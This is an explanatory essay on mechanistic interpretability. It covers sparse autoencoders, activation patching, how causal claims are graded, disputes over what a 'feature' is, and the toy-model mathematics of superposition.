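# Conceptual rigour and evidence in mechanistic interpretability

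## What the field claims about neural networks, and two doubts about it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers try to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output by examining the network's internal parts. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights from data, but they do not choose the method the trained network uses, and they almost never know what it is. Testing the network from outside only partly shows what that method is, because two networks can give the same answers on every test while one relies on a sound rule and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

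*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, sets a practical standard for success. By its definition, someone understands a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

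### Inside a transformer

Most recent work concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two additions as

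h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ the stream as it leaves. (The equations omit a rescaling step.) Nothing in a layer overwrites the stream, so at any depth it equals the first encoding of the tokens plus the sum of everything that earlier parts have added. That is why it makes sense to ask what one part contributed.

The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over the positions in the text, mixes the information at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are therefore the parts that move information between positions in the text. One much-studied type is the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", an induction head works with another head to find what followed "A" earlier, and the model predicts "B".

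The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately, computing MLP(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ turns the stream into a much longer list of numbers, ReLU replaces every negative number in that list with zero, and the matrix W₂ brings the list back to the stream's length. Each entry in the long middle list is a neuron. The number a neuron produces on a given input is its activation, and researchers also use that word for the list of numbers that any larger part of the network produces.

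Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse engineer the computation inside neural networks. The field's first explicit definition, in a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic, compared this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them.

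### Sparse autoencoders

Breaking the network into parts is already hard. Neurons look like the natural units, but many are polysemantic: the same neuron may respond to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them share. If that is right, the useful units are directions that cut across many neurons, and researchers need a way to find them. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first:

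z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line, the encoder, turns an activation h into a list z that is several times longer than h, and ReLU sets many of the entries in z to zero. The second line, the decoder, produces ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the original network's activation space, and the decoder adds these directions together, each scaled by its entry in z. Each entry in z, together with its direction, is a latent. Sharkey and colleagues prefer that word to "feature", which already has several meanings.

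The third line is the quantity that training minimizes. Its first term is the reconstruction error, which keeps ĥ close to h. This term alone would be of little use, because z is longer than h and could copy it without separating anything. The second term penalizes the sizes of the entries in z, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with only a few active latents. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty uses sizes instead of a count of active latents, which would be more direct, because a count doesn't change when the entries change slightly and so provides no useful gradient for training. Designers also hold each column of D at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all of z and lengthening the columns to compensate, without switching off any latents.

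Training produces directions but doesn't assign meanings to them. To label a latent, a researcher or a language model reads the passages that activate the latent most strongly and writes down what they have in common. This method is popular and takes little effort, but it often yields a plausible label even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

### Ablation and activation patching

Knowing when a part is active does not establish what it does, so researchers interfere with the network as it runs. In an ablation, they switch a part off by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace a part's activation on one input with its activation on another.

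Suppose a model correctly completes "2 × (3 + 5) =" with 16, and a researcher suspects that one of its activations holds the inner sum, 8. If the model stops answering 16 when the researcher ablates that activation, the activation mattered somehow. But the same thing would happen if the activation held the number 2, or something that later layers depend on for every input.

Patching allows a sharper test. The researcher runs the model on "3 × (2 + 1) =", gets the answer 9, and records the activation, which should hold 3. The researcher then runs the first prompt again, replacing the original activation with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the model is now in effect computing 2 × 3, and its output should change from 16 to 6. An output of 9 would suggest that the activation carries the whole second problem, or its answer. If the output stays at 16, that would suggest that the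 sum is stored elsewhere or that the model keeps a second copy.

One pair of prompts is weak evidence, so a serious test uses many pairs. Even then, patching cannot detect what the two prompts in a pair have in common. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". This can show which activations make the difference between Rome and Paris, but not where the model represents the fact that the answer is a city. In the arithmetic example, both prompts call for multiplication, so the patch cannot show how the model multiplies.

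### Four levels of claim

With these tools researchers make claims of very different strength. Most fall on one of four levels, which the inner sum can illustrate.

1. The information is present in the activations. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict the sum from the activations and then tries on fresh prompts.
2. Changing the activation changes the output. This takes an intervention, such as an ablation, a patch, or steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations), and a comparison with the effect of a similar change elsewhere in the network.
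3. This part does this step of this computation: it holds the inner sum, which later layers then multiply. The evidence has to include the particular outputs that the hypothesis predicts, 6 and not just anything other than 16, together with tests of rival accounts, for instance that several parts do the same job.
4. The account covers the model's behaviour in general. Here researchers have to predict what the model will do on inputs unlike those from which they derived the account, such as longer expressions, or numbers written out as words.

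Evidence for one level does not establish the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The bottom rung is about association, the middle rung is about the effects of interventions, and the top rung is about counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

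The running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. An experimenter who alters the activations and sees the refusal rate change has shown that the activations affect refusal, but only for the prompts tested. The result does not identify a unique refusal mechanism or show whether the same change would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal). The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded. Even a correct answer holds only for that run of the model, unless the researchers also have a causal model that connects it to other runs.

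### The first doubt: undefined words

A reader can place a claim on one of these levels only if its words have a settled meaning, and often they do not. This is true even of "mechanistic", the word in the field's name, for which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four senses in *Mechanistic?*. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the network's intermediate activations. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. In the narrow cultural sense, work is mechanistic if it comes from a particular community, which grew up around AI safety and largely apart from the older interpretability research in natural language processing. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

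Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his group's work on image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification and were under growing criticism at the time. The distinction was clear in that setting, but the term became ambiguous when the group turned to language models, where other researchers had been studying neurons, attention heads and probes for years.

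The evidence a "mechanistic" paper needs depends on which sense of the word is meant. The narrow technical sense requires interventions, and therefore evidence of at least the second level and usually the third. A probing study at the first level satisfies the broad technical sense, and the cultural senses require no particular level. Some researchers want a stricter standard than any of these, which is a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the usual account of the induction head would not meet this standard, because it does not explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, or how it gets from the earlier occurrences to the prediction "B". The standard can change even within a single document. In setting out the scope of their survey, Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it supports causal claims by intervening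 on the model, but their formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, some pages later, requires only that a study examine internal computations in relation to behaviour.

Much the same is true of the field's technical vocabulary. Bereska and Gavves call the notion of a feature "central yet elusive", and Sharkey and colleagues concede that it still lacks a satisfying formal definition. Ordinary verbs cause as much trouble. "This layer encodes refusal" may mean that a probe can recover refusal from the layer (level one) or that the layer represents refusal for the model's own use (level three). Joshi and colleagues use the verb inconsistently within a single paper. The codebook for their study of claims in the literature puts "encodes" on the top rung of the ladder, but their checklist for authors classes "X encodes Y" as association.

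### The second doubt: claims above their evidence

The other complaint is that researchers establish a claim at one level and report it at a higher one. People in the field make this complaint as much as outsiders do. Sharkey and colleagues write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in the field. Two papers from 2026 tried to measure the problem.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines how ten papers, several of them among the field's best known, treat identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experimental result to support a particular causal claim. A patching study, for example, may need to assume that the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed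 them in part. Five used a score for how well the explanation fits the model in place of a causal argument, and three more added caveats but did not separate the score from the causal argument. The two papers that did separate them were both critiques of existing methods.

The sample was small, Lin and Liu picked it by hand, and only one person coded it. A second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, also found no dedicated section. This adds little evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the body of a paper.

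Joshi and colleagues ran a larger study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the rung each method can reach with the rung the wording implies. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded above their evidence, 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. In a typical one-rung case, researchers describe a patching experiment as the discovery of "the circuit" for a task, where a circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out the task. In a typical two-rung case, researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" something. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space does not explain the pattern.

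The exact figure deserves little weight. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human oversight, and when seven language models repeated the exercise with fixed instructions, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also warn against reading the result as evidence that the findings are wrong, since "encodes" is often a loose way to say "is decodable from". The models' disagreements are more informative than their average estimate. For 70% of the claims, all seven models agreed on what the method could show, but they agreed on what the sentence asserted for only 34%. Much of the uncertainty about how often the field overclaims therefore comes from the first doubt, because nobody can judge how far a claim exceeds its evidence without knowing what it asserts.

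## What a "feature" is supposed to be

When researchers say that a network has a "Golden Gate Bridge feature", they may mean something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, or a property of the input, namely that a text or picture is about the bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces the confusion to the distinction between vehicle and content, which is standard in the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal part that carries the information, and the content is what the information is about. Most definitions of "feature" do not make clear which of the two they refer to, but they need to, because a neuron may carry several contents and a content may be spread over many neurons.

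### Six definitions in use

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the Anthropic paper that set off much of the current work, Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. They were unhappy with it because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature just as it does "cat" and "car", although "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of features. A narrower definition counts only concepts that humans can understand. That would exclude too much, because AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They provisionally settled on a third definition, that a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing.

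Definitions of "feature" still often refer to human concepts. In one passage, Barez and colleagues use the word for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Their formal definition instead describes a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description. The formal definition therefore allows features that humans don't understand, which the first usage rules out.

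Other papers define a feature as the vehicle, the thing that represents a concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another survey, defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word in what it calls the technical sense, to mean an SAE latent. Joshi and colleagues found the word used for neurons, directions and circuit nodes, and attributed this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

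The most recent proposal starts from the network's computation. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, describes parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour, and each should be as simple as possible. Sharkey calls components that meet these conditions "mechanisms" and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without changing the network's output on inputs that don't require that fact.

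### Three tests

A scientifically useful definition of a feature shouldn't presuppose what it defines. It should lead two researchers studying the same network to the same list of features, and it should allow for a network to have none.

| A feature is… | Circular? | Would two researchers get the same list? | Could a network have none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a human concept | No, but "concept" is no clearer than "feature" | No | Yes |
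| any function of the input | No | No, there are infinitely many | No |
| a direction in activation space | No | No, there are infinitely many | No |
| what a large enough network gives a neuron | Slightly | Only if they agree on the large network | Only if someone fixes the size |
| an SAE latent | No | Yes, if they share one SAE | No |
| an input property that activates a mechanism | No | Only if they weigh fewness against simplicity in the same way | Yes, if the weights don't split into simpler parts |

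Elhage and colleagues call their preferred definition "slightly circular". To find out whether a property is a feature, one would train a sufficiently large network and look for a neuron that represents it. If none appears, the property may not be a feature or the network may be too small, and only someone who already knew what the features were could tell which. Fixing the architecture, size and training data in advance would make the definition testable. Vision models give the definition some support, since neurons that detect curves appear reliably in sufficiently sophisticated ones. The evidence from language models is weaker, since the same paper reports that cleanly interpretable neurons seem rare in large ones.

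There are too many directions to count, so papers that define features as directions usually add that the direction must correspond to an interpretable concept, and the definition again depends on the vague term "concept". (Whether networks represent concepts as directions is a separate, empirical question.) Latents can be counted, but the researcher chooses how many there are before training the SAE.

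Sharkey's definition does best on these tests because it explains "mechanism" without mentioning features. In a comment on the post, Adam Shai rewrote the key passage with activations in place of weights and argued that it worked equally well. In his version, circuits of decomposed activations are called "mechanisms", and features are again whatever activates them. His point about the wording is fair, but his version lacks the requirement that the parts add up to one fixed set of weights. That requirement limits how rare and simple the parts can become, whereas an SAE can always have more latents, each active more rarely. Sharkey presents this limit as a theoretical advantage, and wrote in June 2025 that the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to demonstrate it in practice.

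### When two things are one concept

Barez and colleagues also use the word "concept" in their formal definition of a polysemantic neuron. A neuron is polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and if intervening on it changes the behaviour associated with both. Researchers can measure the activations and the behaviour, but they have to decide for themselves whether the concepts are distinct.

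The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that similarity cannot settle whether a group of things forms one concept, because any two things are alike in endlessly many ways. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than a tonne, and neither can hear. On their view, a group forms one concept only given a theory about which similarities matter.

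Suppose a neuron responds to whales, sharks and submarines. A zoologist would say it mixes up a mammal, a fish and a machine, while a sonar operator would say it detects large objects moving under water. Similarly, the standard example of polysemanticity, a neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, might be responding to two shiny round things side by side. A score for "one neuron, one concept" therefore depends partly on how inventive the scorer is. When a language model writes the labels, the score depends on which categories that model tends to use.

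A better standard is how the network uses the neuron. If later layers treat whales and submarines alike, the network itself groups them, not just the person describing the neuron. If later layers use other information to tell the two apart, the neuron is only an ambiguous clue. Finding out which is true requires interventions, and even these may not distinguish between similar interpretations. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a representation about cats rather than cat-shaped things. An experiment can answer that only if it includes cat-shaped things that are not cats.

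### Whether SAE latents are basic units

SAEs seemed to offer a way around this difficulty, because they find candidate units before anyone names a concept. Some researchers conjectured that a large enough SAE would list the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They argue that SAEs do not find such a set.

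One already known reason for doubt was feature splitting, in which a latent in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one. Researchers at Anthropic had found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, that split into three in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In another example, from the discussion under Bussmann and Leask's earlier forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an SAE with 768 latents had one for weekdays, while an SAE with 49,152 had separate latents for the individual days. The weekday direction was close to the average of the directions for the days.

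Splitting might be harmless, like moving from a map of countries to a map of provinces. Feature absorption is worse, because it makes the general latent wrong. Suppose a network represents "bird" by a direction b and what distinguishes penguins from other birds by a perpendicular direction p, both of length one. On the word "penguin" the activation is b + p. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs this perfectly, with both latents at 1, and incurs a sparsity penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. Now replace the p latent with one that points along (b + p)/√2. This latent can reconstruct the activation by itself, at a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. Nothing changes for other birds. The second SAE therefore has a lower training loss, even though its "bird" latent does not activate on penguins. A researcher who reads the passages that activate this latent most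 strongly will see sparrows and eagles, label it "bird", and probably not notice the exception.

The same incentive can replace simple latents with combinations. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could cover these with six latents, two of which would be active for a blue square. A larger SAE could instead have nine latents, one for each coloured shape, so that only one is active at a time. Using a single "blue square" latent is sparser, but it adds no information to "blue" and "square".

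Leask and colleagues tested what larger SAEs add by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method called stitching. They used eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they called the latent novel if this similarity was below 0.7. They then added the latent to the smaller SAE to see whether reconstruction improved.

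Bussmann and Leask put the share of novel latents at about 35% overall. In the comparison they report in most detail, between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) were novel. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". When added to the smaller SAE one at a time, 628 of the novel latents reduced its reconstruction error. Of the 879 other latents, 598 increased it, because the smaller SAE already covered what they represent. The percentages depend on the similarity threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary, and the later paper used 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs. The improvement in reconstruction is firmer evidence that the smaller SAE had missed something.

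Adding latents makes an SAE more complete, but the new ones may not be atomic. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of an SAE's 49,152 latents instead of on the network's activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and described each original direction with about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

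The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" is not a sum of these parts. There is also no more reason to call the parts atomic than to call "Einstein" atomic, because they come from an SAE that also favours sparse descriptions. Geometry alone may not determine which units are basic. If the weekday direction is the average of the seven day directions, then "Monday" can be described as "weekday" plus a correction, or "weekday" can be described as a summary of seven basic units, and the vectors are the same either way. To choose between these descriptions, a researcher would need to know which units later layers use.

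Leask and colleagues' results count heavily against the idea that making an SAE bigger eventually yields the true list of features, though they studied only two small models and no very large SAEs. They found that a larger SAE adds latents that a smaller one missed, but also adds combinations of latents that the smaller one already had.

Williams and colleagues question whether there is a true list of features. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real level, and a "weekday" feature might likewise suit one purpose and a "Monday" feature another. On this view, splitting is a problem only if one assumes a single correct decomposition. Leask and colleagues, who are unsure whether canonical units exist, give similar practical advice, which is to choose the size of the SAE to suit the task. But someone who accepts this view can say how many features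 a network has only relative to a chosen level. The view also doesn't resolve absorption, because a "bird" latent that ignores penguins is mislabelled at every level.

### Why perfect reconstruction does not settle the matter

Both SAEs in the penguin example reconstruct every activation exactly, so we cannot use reconstruction error to choose between them. In general, an SAE has to solve h = Dz, where the dictionary D has more columns than h has entries, so each h has infinitely many solutions z. If D is also unknown, many different dictionaries fit the same data.

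Sparsity can restore uniqueness. Suppose first that D is known, and that two different lists z and z′, each with at most m active latents, produce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2m non-zero entries, some group of at most 2m columns of D is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The size of the smallest such group is the spark of D. If the spark is greater than 2m, no such pair of lists exists, and each activation has at most one description with m or fewer active latents.

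Computing the spark is NP-hard, so practitioners use substitutes, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains. A common one uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two columns. The description is unique if m < ½(1 + 1/μ). This condition is very demanding for realistic SAEs. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and any 1,536 directions in that space must include a pair with an absolute similarity of at least 0.0255. The condition can then guarantee uniqueness for at most 20 active latents, but the SAE of that size in the stitching experiments used 39.5 on average. Its descriptions might still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Weaker conditions exist, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn make the problem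 identifiable. The paper adds that the usual encoder, which is nearly linear, may be too simple to find the right description even when one exists.

In practice D is not known, and the SAE has to learn it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features are identifiable, even when they outnumber the dimensions, under conditions that include a cap on how many are present in each data point. The theorem identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data. A different criterion can pick a different set. For example, three colours and three shapes make a smaller set than nine coloured shapes, but the usual sparsity penalty is lower for the nine.

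*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a result by Cui and colleagues, who show that SAEs recover features that are extremely sparse and whose directions have no positive dot products with one another. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, and related features such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" could not have similar directions. Results of this kind assume that the data are sparse sums of fixed features, and establish when a method would find those features. Researchers disagree about whether a language model's activations have this structure.

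### Whether the field needs a definition yet

Many researchers would reply that none of this should delay the research. Elhage and colleagues think it important not to commit to a definition too early, and cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often mathematicians revise definitions during research. Sharkey and colleagues say that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. The history of the gene is a good precedent. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909 without saying what a gene was made of, and geneticists made decades of progress before anyone knew the structure of DNA. They also kept the concept after Seymour Benzer showed in the 1950s that the unit of function and the unit of recombination, which they had treated as one thing, were different.

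But early geneticists had an agreed procedure whose results could contradict them, which interpretability researchers mostly lack. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant used how often fruit flies inherited traits together to place six genes in a line. If gene A lay close to B and B close to C, he could use the map to predict how often A and C would separate, and breeding more flies could prove the prediction wrong. Other laboratories could repeat the crosses and get the same order. For "feature" to deserve the same tolerance, researchers who use different SAEs or different methods on one network should find the same units, or units related in predictable ways. They should also be able to use the units to predict something that played no part in finding them, such as the effect of an intervention on new inputs.

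The evidence so far is mixed. Curve detectors come close to the genetic standard, since they recur across vision models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved the weights of SAEs between language models of different sizes and found that the models' representation spaces were highly similar. This is good evidence that the models share something, but weaker evidence for the latents themselves, because a map that aligns two spaces will carry over any list of directions, well chosen or not. But latents change with the SAE's size and training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text usually lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. Sharkey, writing alone, has come to think many of the field's conceptual problems stem from the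 lack of a definition of "feature".

The reply therefore works for claims about a particular candidate feature. A researcher can show that a direction responds to curves, and that changing it changes what the network does, without a general theory of features, just as Sturtevant could map a gene for eye colour without knowing about DNA. The reply doesn't work for claims about all of a network's features, such as how many there are or whether an SAE has found most of them. Those claims need a rule for what counts as one feature, and at present what counts varies with the size of the SAE.

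## What "superposition" means and whether it has a formal definition

The field usually defines superposition as having more features than dimensions. This definition depends on the word "feature", which has no settled meaning. That is not a problem in small artificial networks, where the experimenter invents the features, but it is in a language model.

### Where the word comes from

In physics, superposition means adding solutions of a linear equation. If two waves each satisfy the equation, so does their sum, which is why a violin string can carry several vibrations at once. Interference, in which overlapping waves strengthen or cancel each other, depends on this property. *Test of some Fundamental Principles in Physics via Quantum Interference* (2008) reports that interference generally disappears when the equation is not linear. In quantum mechanics, a superposition is a weighted sum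 of states, such as a particle being "here" and the particle being "there". In linear algebra, every vector is a weighted sum of basis vectors, and a basis never has more vectors than the space has dimensions.

The idea reached the study of neural networks in the 1980s. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) credits the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1986) with the point that a network's concepts need not correspond to individual neurons. Smolensky later represented structured objects, such as sentences, by adding one vector for each part. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg described a problem that such addition creates, the "superposition catastrophe". Suppose a red triangle activates the neurons for "red" and "triangle", and a blue square activates those for "blue" and "square". When both shapes appear, all four neurons are active,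 as they would be for a blue triangle and a red square.

Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, gave "superposition" its present use in *Zoom In* (2020). In an image classifier, they found a neuron that detected cars, but the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They suggested that this let the network use fewer neurons. Because cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers could still distinguish them. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues explicitly described superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions.

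As in physics, superposition in neural networks involves adding vectors, but the requirement that features outnumber dimensions is new. Non-linearity also has the opposite effect. A non-linear term in a wave equation destroys superposition, whereas a non-linear step in a neural network, such as ReLU, makes superposition useful by filtering out interference. Researchers are still extending the term. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) also applies it to a network's weights, as "weight superposition".

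### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could hold more features than dimensions at all, so they invented the features. The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which is one feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

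h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back. The importance Iᵢ sets how heavily errors on feature i count. Substituting the first line into the second shows what the network computes for feature i before the ReLU:

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal and the second is interference, which is zero only if Wᵢ is perpendicular to the direction of every other active feature.

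Without the ReLU, the network represents the m most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, because the interference from any further feature would outweigh the benefit. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores depends on sparsity. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored two. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

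The ReLU makes the difference because, when only one feature is active, it removes any negative interference that the feature causes elsewhere. A negative bias b can also remove small positive interference, though it shrinks the signal. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated the basic results.

### The smallest case

Two equally important features and one dimension are enough to show the trade-off. Let each feature be active with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other. The network can share the dimension by setting W = [1, −1] and b = 0, which gives

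h = x₁ − x₂, x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.7 and the output is (0.7, 0), which is exactly right. Errors arise only when both features are active. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, the output is (0.3, 0), and both entries are 0.4 too low. Each error always equals the smaller of the two values. For two independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average square of the smaller one is

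∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

The two errors together therefore cost 1/3 on average when both features are active. That happens with probability p², so sharing costs p²/3.

The alternative is W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. The best the network can then do for the second is to guess its mean, p/2, and the cost is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is cheaper when

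p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

Dividing by p and collecting terms gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.0033 with sharing and about 0.0308 with dropping, which is about nine times as large.

The 4/7 threshold is specific to these weights and this distribution. Slightly larger weights or a small positive bias would reduce the error when both features are active, so the best shared code has the lower expected error up to a somewhat higher p. If the features were either on or off, sharing would give an expected error of 2p² and dropping one feature would give p − p², so the threshold would fall to 1/3. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found a third arrangement by exactly solving a version without biases. When both features are important and often active, both can take weights of about 1/√2 with the same sign. The network then outputs the average of the two for each. The expected error is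 p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature and guessing its mean.

How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that no linear decoder can explain more than half of either feature's variance in this shared code, however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder explains about 95% at p = 0.1, and the share approaches 100% as p falls. A linear probe trained on h would therefore score poorly on a feature that the network could recover almost perfectly.

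### How many directions fit

A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can contain far more that are nearly perpendicular. If we generate N directions by choosing the sign of every entry with a coin toss, the cosine similarity of any two is an average of d random signs, and the chance that its size exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above ε is less than N²e^(−dε²/2). This is below one if N is at most e^(dε²/4), so at least one outcome of the coin tosses has no such pair. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, there are therefore at least about 28,000 directions whose pairwise similarities are no larger than 0.1 in size. If we allow similarities up to 0.2, there are more than 10¹⁷.

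Having many directions available does not determine how many features a network can use, because the network has to read features from sums of those directions. When k features are active, each can add an error of up to ε to the reading of another, so the total error can reach kε. Even with ideal spacing, different inputs can be indistinguishable. For example, three directions in a plane, 120° apart, add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same h as an input with none, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

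Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. If at most k of n entries are non-zero, roughly k log(n/k) measurements are enough, given a suitable matrix and a decoder that searches for a sparse solution. A neural network layer cannot run such a search. Shi and colleagues report that close to k² measurements are needed when a single linear map has to work for every combination of k active features.

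The common claim that a network can store exponentially many features holds if the number active at once stays fixed while the total grows. In the toy model, however, each of the n features is active with a fixed probability p, so about pn are active at once. Elhage and colleagues show that the compressed-sensing bound then requires the number of dimensions, m, to be at least proportional to n·p·log(1/p). For a given p, the number of recoverable features can therefore grow only in proportion to m.

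### A definition and its hard cases

Elhage and colleagues also gave a test: a linear representation is in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. As written, the test is too easy to pass. WᵀW is an n × n matrix with rank at most m, so it is never invertible when there are more features (n) than dimensions (m). Even W = [1, 0] passes, though it stores one feature and discards the other.

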